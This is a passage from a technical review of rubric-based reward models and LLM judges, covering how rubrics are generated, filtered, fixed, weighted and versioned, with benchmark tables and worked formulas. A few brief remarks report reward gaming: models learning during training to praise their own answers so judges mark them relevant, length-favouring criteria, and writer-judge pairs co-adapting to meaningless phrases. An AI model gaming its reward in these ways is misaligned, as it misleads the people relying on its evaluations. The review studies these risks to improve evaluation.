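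A judge next compared the answers under the complete rubric. If a prompt had several ranked answers, the judge compared every pair, and the rubric survived if at least half the verdicts matched the labels:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal P} \mathbb 1\big[\hat\ell_{ab} = \ell_{ab}\big] \ge 0.5.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of pairs, $\ell_{ab}$ is the label, $\hat\ell_{ab}$ is the judge's verdict, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the label and verdict match and 0 otherwise. The researchers then discarded the individual pairs the judge got wrong.

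This is a weak test, since guessing also gets about half the pairs right. A prompt with two answers has only one pair, so one correct verdict is enough, and the model wrote the rubric after seeing that pair and its label. Many of the labels also came from models, not people. Liu, Xu and colleagues used two existing reward models to rank the answers to the science and medical prompts, so agreement on those prompts means agreement with those models. They acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the models and data used to create them.

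Rubric-RM consists of two trained Qwen3-8B models. The first, trained on the surviving rubrics, writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the second uses that rubric to judge the answers. Because the first model never sees the answers, its rubric cannot hint at the winner, unlike DeepSeek-GRM's principles. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 over ten test sets, mostly of chat and instruction following. The best 7-billion-parameter competitor, a version of RM-R1, averaged 61.7, and a Qwen3-8B that wrote rubrics and judged with them without further training averaged 57.7.

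Those figures reflect both better rubrics and a better-trained judge. Another comparison in *OpenRubrics* holds the judge fixed. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 on its own and 71.3 with rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini. Nearly half of that gain came from one test of precise instructions, where its score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. However, its accuracy on the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

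A published case shows the benefit of listing a user's explicit instructions in the rubric. The user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, and two 7-billion-parameter judges preferred an answer that broke the limit. Rubric-RM, which had listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the other answer. Its rubric also included five general principles, such as originality and a consistent tone, which were hardly needed to reach the verdict.

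Surplus principles like these are common. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in existing data had at least seven criteria. When they deleted one to three at random and retrained a reward model, its validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. A filter that passes or fails whole rubrics would be expected to leave such a surplus, because it gives no reason to drop a criterion that adds nothing.

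A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, analyses the two answers before writing any criteria. It picks the dimensions of quality that matter for the prompt and assesses each answer on them. It must support every assessment with a passage from the instruction and a passage from the answer. It then writes a short rubric based on the differences between the two assessments, which is kept if a judge using it picks the answer labelled as preferred.

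The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B rubric writer on 3,000 examples. With its rubrics, an untuned Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 83.5% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. The same judge averaged 76.4% without rubrics and 79.0% when the writer was trained on rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step, so the analysis accounts for most of the gain. Accuracy was still 81.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and formatting favour the worse answer, so the rubrics do not simply reward length.

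The CDRRM writer, however, is given both answers when it writes the rubric. In one case, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a short paragraph, and the other is a long, heavily formatted report that stops mid-sentence. The rubric's two hard rules are that the summary must not break off mid-sentence and must not have headings or bullet points that the user didn't ask for. Hardly anyone would think of the first rule from the prompt alone. The verdict is correct, but the writer had in effect reached it before the judge began. Such a rubric may be useful as a record of why one answer lost, but it is not useful as a standard set in advance for comparing models.

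### Extracting a small general set

A rubric that fits one pair of responses may be useless for the next prompt. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a way to extract a few general principles from many specific ones without training a model. Qwen3-32B writes a rubric for a labelled pair and uses it to judge the pair. If the verdict is wrong, the model revises the rubric, for up to ten rounds.

Repeated attempts make this filter easy to pass. A judge that guessed at random would have a 99.9% chance of getting a pair right at least once in ten attempts. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the share of pairs that passed rose from 86.1% at the start to 95.8% by the last round, but that rise alone does not show that the rubrics improved. Accuracy on new pairs is better evidence. On RewardBench 2, the finished principles reached 82.3% accuracy with revision and 79.8% without it.

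The next step removes near-duplicates. A program turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning, and builds up a set of criteria by repeatedly adding the one that most increases the coding rate:

$$\mathcal C(E) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}E^\top E\Big).$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors of the $m$ chosen criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ controls how finely the measure distinguishes the criteria. For two criteria with vectors of length 1 and similarity $s$, setting $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}$ to 1 gives a determinant of $4 - s^2$. Unrelated criteria ($s=0$) score 0.69 and identical ones ($s=1$) score 0.55, so the program favors the unrelated pair.

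This step compares the principles' meanings rather than their verdicts, so it might keep both A and B from the burn example, which are worded differently but lead to the same verdicts. It also doesn't use the labels again, so a principle that passed the first filter alongside better ones isn't retested.

The process stopped after 70 of the 4,626 available pairs because new criteria were adding little. Qwen3-32B then grouped the remaining criteria into five themes, each with practical tips. The researchers measured each theme's coverage, precision and contribution on labelled test pairs. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the theme alone produces a preference, and precision is how often that preference is right. Contribution is the accuracy lost when the theme is removed from the set.

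| Theme | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Strict adherence | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Narrative fidelity | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

No theme is reliable alone, given that guessing would be right half the time, but each adds something to the set. Clarity contributes more than factual accuracy. The labellers may have cared more about clarity, or the judge may be better at detecting clear writing than false statements. An evaluator who cares most about factual accuracy would not want to base the themes' relative importance on these labels.

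Adding the five themes to its prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 74.4% to 80.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained scalar model of the same size, scored 78.2%. Careful selection accounted for only part of the gain. Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% without rubrics, 79.1% with rubrics drawn at random from the same pool, and 82.3% with the selected ones.

Qwen3-32B's themes also helped a model from another company, raising GPT-4o's score on RewardBench 2 from 72.0% to 79.0%. The themes were fixed before the test, so they could not contain hints about which response was the winner. But transfer isn't guaranteed, even within one family of models. Qwen3-14B fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on RM-Bench with the themes from HelpSteer3, but rose to 88.7% with themes from another preference set, UltraFeedback. An evaluator who changes the judge should therefore check the principles again.

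### Training the writer and the judge in turns

Rubric-RM's writer and judge learned separately by imitating examples. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a writer and a judge to work together. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with the same kind of imitation, then alternates between two phases of reinforcement learning.

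In one phase, the writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per prompt. The judge receives a reward for picking the labelled answer and another for addressing every criterion. In the other phase, the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if the judge picks the labelled answer using the writer's rubric, and 0 otherwise. Selection now happens during training, because rubrics that lead to correct verdicts become more likely.

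The judge goes first because a poor judge gives the writer a noisy signal. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right with rubric $r$, and let $u_r$ be the direction in which training would move the writer's weights to make $r$ more likely. Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the writer's update $\hat g$ has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb E\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\|u_r\|^2\big] + \text{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big).$$

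The first part comes from randomness in the verdict. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second part comes from differences between rubrics, and it disappears from the judge's own training when the rubric stays fixed.

The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. On the ten test sets used for Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 and Rubric-RM 70.1, each using two Qwen3-8B models. When the writer was trained first, Rubric-ARM's average fell to 72.4. Rubric-ARM slightly outscored the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 (73.3 and 74.0) but scored below Gemini-2.5-Flash with a plain prompt (78.5). On pairs of creative texts, a type of material it was not trained on, it scored 63.2, compared with 60.3 for Rubric-RM.

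A rubric is rewarded if it works for one particular judge, and the two models learn from each other over several rounds. Training could therefore produce phrases that lead this judge to the right verdict but mean little to a person or another model, making the principles hard to read or reuse. Measuring the pair's accuracy would not detect this problem.

### Letting the judge reject a rubric

Selection can also happen during judging. In their system C2, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to decide whether to trust a rubric before using it. The method requires preference labels but no rubrics from people or larger models.

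They first measure how strongly the untrained model favours the labelled answer $l$ over the other answer $\bar l$:

$$m = \log p(l) - \log p(\bar l).$$

The model then writes 16 rubrics for the pair, and the researchers measure $m$ again under each. A rubric is helpful if $m$ ends up above zero and above its starting value. It is misleading if $m$ ends up below zero and below its starting value. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for the labelled answer, so that $m = 0.41$. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives $m = 1.39$ and is helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 gives $m = -0.85$ and is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because $m$ falls but the model still picks the labelled answer.

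C2 uses the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair of answers as training data. It trains the rubric writer to favor the helpful one, and it trains the judge to tell the two rubrics apart and to pick the better answer. When C2 evaluates a new pair, the judge first labels the rubric. If the label is "misleading", the judge starts again without a rubric.

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

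| Average accuracy (%) | Tulu 3, 8B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubrics | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| The same judge with self-generated rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| The same judge with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Self-generated rubrics made one judge worse and barely improved the other. C2 improved both. With Qwen3, it did as well as rubrics from a model four times the size, but with Tulu 3 it fell 12 points short of the larger model's rubrics. Filtering therefore cannot make up for a model that seldom generates good candidate rubrics.

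The ability to reject rubrics helped most when few of the rubrics were good. Kawabata and Sugawara reduced the share of good rubrics on their 300 test pairs from 90% to 10%. The ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. When 90% of the rubrics were good, however, the Tulu 3 version of C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected some rubrics that would have helped. C2 also used about 2.5 times as much text per judgement. When the ordinary judge used the same amount of text for repeated votes, it still scored about two points lower than C2.

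C2's definition of "helpful" has the same gap as any label-agreement filter, because a rubric that demands detail will raise $m$ whenever the labelled answer is the longer one. C2's rubric writer also sees both answers, as CDRRM's does.

### The same model with three different baselines

CDRRM, C2 and Auto-Rubric all report results for Qwen3-8B with and without rubrics, which makes it possible to compare the gains.

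| Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) | RewardBench, without → with | RM-Bench, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CDRRM, untuned judge | 79.7 → 90.4 | 74.7 → 86.1 |
| C2, trained judge | 89.8 → 91.8 | 81.3 → 87.8 |
| Auto-Rubric, no training | 92.9 → 93.5 | 86.9 → 88.3 |

The final scores are close, but the starting scores for the same model differ by more than 12 points, so the gains are larger where the starting score is lower. On both benchmarks, *Auto-Rubric* reports a higher score without rubrics than *CDRRM* reports with them. The teams used different prompts, and Auto-Rubric took a vote over five judgements on RewardBench but used only one judgement on RM-Bench. A better plain prompt might therefore have produced part of CDRRM's large improvement. Auto-Rubric's larger gain on RewardBench 2 suggests that selected principles still help a well-prompted judge on harder material.

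### Testing a principle without labels

An evaluator may have no labelled pairs for a new kind of prompt. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each criterion on answers that a model writes for the purpose. Their system starts with an empty rubric and proposes one criterion at a time, or splits an existing criterion into finer ones. Each new criterion must pass two trials.

In the first trial, a model writes an answer that satisfies the new criterion and every criterion already in the rubric. The model then writes a second version, changed as little as possible, that breaks only the new criterion. A second model checks that both answers meet these conditions, and a comparator, also a language model, picks the better one. The criterion passes if the comparator prefers the answer that satisfies it.

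This trial alone is too easy to pass, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that an answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. When an answer is edited to break this criterion, it loses its reasoning and only "(C)" remains, so the comparator prefers the original. The criterion passes even though a good answer could justify the choice in a single step.

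The second trial therefore starts from the best answer the model can write while breaking the criterion. In this example, the answer might be that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits this answer to satisfy the criterion. The comparator does not rate the edited answer as better, so the system rejects the criterion.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could spot a bad criterion just by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three public benchmarks and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to identify the better rubric. It succeeded more often when it compared answers written to satisfy the rubrics (84%, 91% and 73% of cases) than when it compared the rubrics' text (72%, 40% and 38%).

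In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini checked each answer against them, giving every criterion equal weight. Accuracy averaged 79.2% over nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one attempt. With only the first trial, the average was 76.1%, and with only the second it was 77.3%.

The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 89.6% on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 68.0% on RM-Bench's chat questions and from 67.1% to 68.5% on JudgeBench's coding questions. The prime-number example suggests why, since its rubric contains the criterion "Select (C) 29". When a question has one correct answer, the writer can solve it and put the solution in the rubric, so GPT-4.1-mini only has to check for a match. This is useful, but it is closer to supplying a reference answer than to finding a good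 principle. The smaller gain on chat better indicates how much the method helps with open-ended answers.

The same experiment tested the rubric writers from Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM with GPT-4.1-mini in place of their own judges. They averaged 67.0% and 67.7%, below the rubrics from one attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is consistent with the concern that a writer trained with one judge may not work well with another, but does not prove it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter writers, and many of the questions were about mathematics or code, while the writers had trained on general prompts. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, Rubric-ARM's writer scored highest, at 78.0%.

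Removing the labels also removes an outside check on the comparator's judgements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparator may misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code. A comparator that favours long answers would be just as serious a problem, because "Explains every step in detail" from the burn example could then pass both trials. A small set of human labels on the new models' answers would reveal this bias, provided that the shorter answer is better in a substantial share of the pairs.

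## Fixing the principles or adapting them to each case

An evaluator also has to decide how widely each principle applies. One rubric can cover the whole test, or the rubric can change with each task, prompt or even judgement. A narrower rubric fits its case better, but fewer answers share it, and scores given under different rubrics are not comparable.

### Five levels of fixing

| The rubric stays the same for | Relevance | What the evaluator can compare |
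|---|---|---|
| The whole test | General standards only, such as clarity | All answers, on the same standards |
| One type of task | Standards that suit, say, essays or code | Answers within that type |
| One prompt | The facts and limits in that request | Every model's answer to that prompt |
| One set of answers | The differences between those answers | Answers in the set |
| One judgement | Whatever the judge picks out on that run | Answers that the judge scores together on that run |

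Prompt-specific rubrics still allow a fair comparison of models' average scores, because every model answers the same prompts and is scored against the same rubric on each one. If a rubric is written for particular answers to a prompt, it does not cover a new model's answers.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges told good answers from bad ones more reliably with rubrics that people had written for each query than with coarser rubrics or none. Rubrics that models wrote for each query were typically generic and under-specified, so an evaluator who relies on a model to write them may gain less. Showing models existing rubrics for similar queries improved the rubrics they wrote.

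A method can also combine fixed principles with case-specific ones. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a stored rubric for each category of task in graphical interfaces, and the model can add up to two checks for each instruction. Each added check must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction. *PReMISE* (2026) instead extracts 20 reusable rubrics from each of four preference datasets.

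### How a changing rubric picks the winner

Suppose models X and Y answer the same prompt. X scores 9 for brevity and 5 for completeness, and Y scores 6 and 8.

| Weights for brevity and completeness | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 30/70 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Either rubric gives a fair comparison if the judge applies it to both models. But if the judge uses the first rubric for X and the second for Y, X wins by 7.8 to 7.4. Swapping the rubrics makes Y win by 6.6 to 6.2, even though neither model's answers have changed.

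If the judge picked one of the two rubrics at random for each answer, both models would average 7.0 over many runs, which amounts to a 50/50 weighting that nobody chose. The problem is worse when the rubric depends on the answer. The judge may stress brevity after reading a brief answer and completeness after reading a thorough one. X would then win by 7.8 to 7.4 every time, so more runs would not correct the error.

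A fixed list of principles without weights has a similar problem. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while Answer B selects one option and stays within 12 words. Answer A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another.

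One proposal is for evaluators to declare a range of acceptable weights and name a winner only if the same answer wins across the whole range. If the weight on brevity may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, answer X's lead over answer Y runs from −1.2 to +1.2, so the evaluator names no winner. If the weight must lie between 0.55 and 0.7, the lead runs from 0.3 to 1.2, and X wins.

Judges often settle conflicts between criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion and told them to declare a conflict undetermined. With reasoning turned off, the models correctly judged every pair without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both display orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria, although the prompt forbade majority voting.

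In a related test with reasoning turned on, three models made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a missing weight. When GPT-6.1-sol judged the text of answers under a rubric that didn't specify the trade-off, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. An evaluator therefore needs to fix the weights, or another rule for combining verdicts, along with the principles.

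### Writing principles before or after reading the answers

A judge that reads the answers before writing its rubric can fit the rubric to the answer it already favours. If it favours the shorter answer, it can give brevity 70% of the weight, and to a reader the rubric will look sensible and correctly applied. A model that writes the rubric from the prompt alone can't do this, because it doesn't have the answers.

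*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes an instruction for writing rubrics this way, which it uses as a baseline. The model identifies the task and its stated constraints, outlines what a strong answer needs, and lists likely failures. It then writes four to seven questions that a judge can check independently. The model must not invent details about any candidate answer.

A rubric written from the prompt alone misses faults that its writer did not foresee. An evaluator can reduce this problem by showing the writer some answers from models outside the comparison. Those answers reveal common faults without indicating which candidate a principle would favour.

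Liu and colleagues suggested, for efficiency, that DeepSeek-GRM write and store its principles before any critique. The evaluator would still write them for each query and the responses it is about to rate. Storing them would keep them constant over repeated critiques of the same responses. If a new model joined the comparison, the evaluator would have to either apply the old principles to that model's responses unchanged or write new ones and judge every model again.

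*Open Rubric System* (2026) makes a related criticism of trained judges, including those that follow principles. Their standards usually remain part of the model's behaviour, so evaluators have no stable text to edit.

### CE-RM: the same criteria for every answer

In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested shared criteria using Qwen3-Max, a large general model that scored each answer separately. In the direct setting, the model analysed and scored the answer. In the explicit setting, it wrote criteria from the query and one answer before scoring that answer, so each answer had its own criteria. In the unified setting, it wrote criteria from the query alone and used them for every answer.

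| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Explicit criteria | Unified criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 answers per query | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2, 4 answers | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench, 6 answers | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Unified criteria beat explicit ones by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on the three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the number of answers. This is plausible, because more answers create more chances for mismatched criteria, but the benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty. In the unified setting, the criteria writer doesn't see the answers and all the answers share the same criteria, and either change could explain the gain.

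Hu and colleagues then trained CE-RM-4B, a GRM with 4 billion parameters, to work in the unified way. For each training query, the model writes four sets of criteria from the query alone. It then scores the preferred answer and the rejected answer twice under each set. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of score comparisons that the preferred answer wins:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n_e^2}\sum_{j,k} \mathbb 1\big[s^c_j > s^r_k\big].$$

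Here $n_e$ is the number of evaluations per answer, $s^c_j$ is a score for the preferred answer, and $s^r_k$ is a score for the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer scores 8 and 6.5 and the rejected answer scores 7 and 6. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward. The evaluation that gave the 8 gets 1 because 8 is higher than both rejected scores, and the one that gave the 6.5 gets 0.5 because 6.5 is higher than only one of them.

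CE-RM averages over several evaluations that use the same criteria, so one bad critique lowers the reward for good criteria less than it does in SPCT. But the reward still depends on the final scores, so criteria that merely favour length can receive a high reward.

CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best 8-billion-parameter pointwise model tested. On RewardBench it scored 89.0%, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 86.0%. The number of criteria sets in training affected the average, which was 74.4% with two sets and four evaluations per answer, even though the model produced almost as many texts per query (18 instead of 20).

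An evaluator can use unified criteria without training a model. Qwen3-Max scored 79.8% on RewardBench 2 this way, compared with 74.6% for CE-RM-4B. However, the prompt behind CE-RM's first training examples lets the judge adjust a score for aspects that the criteria missed. This makes scores less comparable because answers can gain or lose marks under standards they do not share. A strict comparison requires removing this adjustment or at least recording it.

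### RULERS: locking a human rubric

Some organisations already have a human-written rubric, but a judge may interpret it differently when the prompt's wording or the order of criteria changes. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, designed RULERS to turn such a rubric into a fixed procedure for a frozen judge (a model whose weights do not change).

RULERS uses a language model to convert the rubric into a bundle that contains the traits to assess, a checklist, descriptions of score levels, and rules for evidence. Repeating the conversion might produce a different bundle, so RULERS saves the first one and reuses it for every text in the task. It also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the bundle's contents. If someone edits the bundle, the hash no longer matches.

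The judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. It must cite evidence, and a program checks the citations against the text where possible. If trait $k$ has the checklist $\mathcal C_k$ and item $j$ receives the mark $d_j$, the trait's raw value is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal C_k} d_j}{2|\mathcal C_k|}.$$

Marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0 add up to 5 out of 8, or 0.625, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A small regression model then converts the judge's trait scores to the human raters' scale. Hong and colleagues fitted this model on 200 human-scored texts and kept it fixed for the test.

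Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with human scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors most. On student essays, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.71 with RULERS, 0.49 with the best rival method, and 0.44 when simply asked for a score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reached 0.68 with RULERS and 0.42 with the best rival. But on summaries, Llama-3.1-8B did worse with RULERS (0.21) than with an ordinary checklist method (0.26).

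RULERS had an advantage in this comparison because it was calibrated to human scores on 200 labelled texts, and the rival methods had no such calibration. Hong and colleagues report further tests in which calibration alone did not explain the gains. Anyone who uses RULERS needs to repeat the calibration after changing the judge model, because the new one may be stricter or more lenient.

Fixing the wording of the principles does not guarantee that the judge follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand.

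### Why a fixed rubric goes out of date

People need criteria to grade answers, but grading answers changes their idea of what the criteria should be. The 2024 paper on EvalGen, a tool that helps people build evaluations with a language model, named this "criteria drift". For example, someone who wants concise answers might realise only after reading several that a one-word answer is too short. A rubric that the evaluator fixes before reading any answers will therefore probably need revising.

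*GrowLoop* (2026) revises its rubric for evaluating conversations. A model infers criteria from human scores, and another model applies them to the same cases to see whether its scores match the human ones. The system then generates new test cases and runs several models on them. When the results show a gap in the rubric, people add new examples and the rubric changes.

Reading a criterion does not reveal every problem with it. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that a criterion can make sense and still give unstable verdicts or fail to separate good answers from bad. Its remedy is to calibrate criteria using actual responses.

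New models also fail in new ways. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models learned during training to praise their own answers. A model might call its advice the most relevant available, and the judge would then mark it as relevant. Few people would have written a rubric rule against this before seeing it happen.

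### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues developed OnlineRubrics to update rubrics while a model trains. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from a control, which is either the initial model or the model from the previous step. It turns differences that the rubric does not yet cover into new weighted criteria, then removes duplicates. Eight comparisons per prompt usually produce about eight new criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is

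$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k f_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $f_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 9, is mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and both score 1, though one also includes an unnecessary fact about solubility. If the evaluator adds a criterion with a weight of 3 for leaving out irrelevant facts, the answer without the extra fact still scores 1, but the other drops to 9/12, or 0.75, although its text hasn't changed.

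The tidier answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. This is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues present it as a desirable feature that the old rubric overlooked. A new criterion based on it would reward the same error in later answers. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check new criteria before they are used.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with different rubrics. The table shows their results on general prompts, with the previous-step version of OnlineRubrics in the last row. The first column is the score on separate prompts with human-written rubrics, and the others are win rates on two chat benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the advantage of long answers.

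| Rubric in training | Human-rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written plus online criteria | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Online criteria raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.4, about the same gain as with the fixed list. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from longer answers. The version that used the initial model as its control did slightly better on the length-controlled measure, at 31.5. On Arena-Hard and the human rubrics, the gains were smaller, but online criteria did better than the fixed list.

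These results support changing the rubric during training. For their own measurements, however, Rezaei and colleagues used only the fixed, human-written rubrics, without the criteria the method had added. Otherwise, they could not have told whether scores changed because the model had improved or because the rubric was different.

Some training methods also change the weights of the criteria. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group of answers under each criterion and gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers and do not duplicate one another. It then combines these weights with preset ones. Models trained this way averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.24 with the preset weights alone. In offline evaluation, the same approach would make every model's score depend on the other models being evaluated. If all the answers were equally accurate,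 the comparison would give accuracy no weight, but adding one inaccurate model could increase accuracy's weight in every model's score.

### Refining a rubric over several rounds

Models can also revise rubrics between rounds of judging. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* cites work by Wang and Blanco (2026) that generates rubrics and refines them using feedback from a meta-judge, a model that assesses the evaluation itself. A meta-judge can catch vague or missing criteria, but human labels are still needed to detect any bias the meta-judge shares with the judge.

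*Rubricon* (2026) alternates between adding criteria and pruning them. After a second round, its rubrics consistently ranked answers more like expert-written rubrics did.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows that revision can reverse a result. The researchers used a model to revise the instruction for writing rubrics that judge a passage of text. With the original instruction, the judge preferred a model's writing to that of human experts, but by the fourth round of revision it preferred the experts' writing. The revising model had been told to widen the gap in the experts' favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", so the reversal is weak evidence that the new rubrics are better. However, an evaluator who compared scores from before and after the reversal would draw the wrong conclusion about the writers.

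The same problem can arise within one evaluation. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) propose Learning While Evaluating, in which a judge updates its instructions as it works through the cases. If it judged all of model X's answers before model Y's, it would apply different instructions to the two models. An evaluator could avoid this by having the judge update its instructions on practice answers, then freezing them before the comparison.

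### Versioning a rubric and rescoring old answers

An evaluator can benefit from both approaches by changing the rubric between evaluations and keeping it fixed within each one. Suppose the evaluator scores X in March, giving completeness 30% of the weight. By September, completeness seems more important, so the evaluator raises its weight to 70% before scoring Y. In the records, X leads by 7.8 to 7.4, but those scores use different weights. When the evaluator rescores X's old answer with the new weights, X gets 6.2 and Y leads by 1.2 points.

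The following procedure prevents this mistake.

1. **Save the complete version.** Record the principles, weights, score levels and rule for combining verdicts, together with the exact judge, its instructions, its sampling settings and any calibration. Give the version a number and a hash. If a model writes a rubric for each prompt, save the rubrics themselves.
2. **Keep the raw material.** Store every answer and the verdict on each principle. A total score alone cannot be recalculated under new weights.
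3. **Collect changes during a round, but apply them afterwards.** Record the reason for each one. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) offers useful categories: a criterion may be too broad, redundant or unclear about when it applies, or the rubric may have missed a concern.
4. **Test the draft on practice answers from every model.** A rubric that the evaluator revises only after reading Y's failures will tend to count against Y. Check agreement with human labels and the stability of verdicts before accepting the draft.
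5. **Freeze the new version and rescore the old answers.** The amount of work depends on what changed.

| Change | Work on the stored answers |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Recalculate the totals from the stored verdicts |
| A new or reworded principle, with a separate judgement for each principle | Judge every answer on that principle, then recalculate |
| A new or reworded principle, with one judgement for the whole rubric | Judge every answer again, because the change may affect the other verdicts |
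| A new judge or new instructions | Judge every answer again and repeat any calibration |

6. **Report the comparison under both versions for one round.** If the order of the models changes, say which change in the rubric caused it.

The evaluator should not convert old scores by adding a constant, because new weights can change each model's score by a different amount. In the example, they lower X's score by 1.6 points and raise Y's by 0.8. If rescoring everything is impractical, the evaluator can draw one random sample of prompts, judge every model's answers to them under the new version, and compare the models on that sample alone.

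## Checking generated principles against expert ones

An evaluator can also check a model-written rubric by comparing it with one an expert wrote for the same prompt. The comparison shows which requirements the model left out and can be done before anyone has judged an answer. In *RubricBench*, a March 2026 benchmark built for this comparison, judges picked the better answer far more often with expert criteria than with their own. Its test pairs are unusually difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary prompts.

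### How to score a generated rubric

Suppose an expert writes four criteria for the burn prompt. The answer should tell the reader to cool the burn under running water, avoid ice and butter, cover the burn loosely, and see a doctor if certain signs appear. A model writes five criteria without seeing the expert's. Two of them, on running water and seeing a doctor, match the expert's. The other three ask for clear writing, a reassuring tone, and advice to remove rings before the finger swells.

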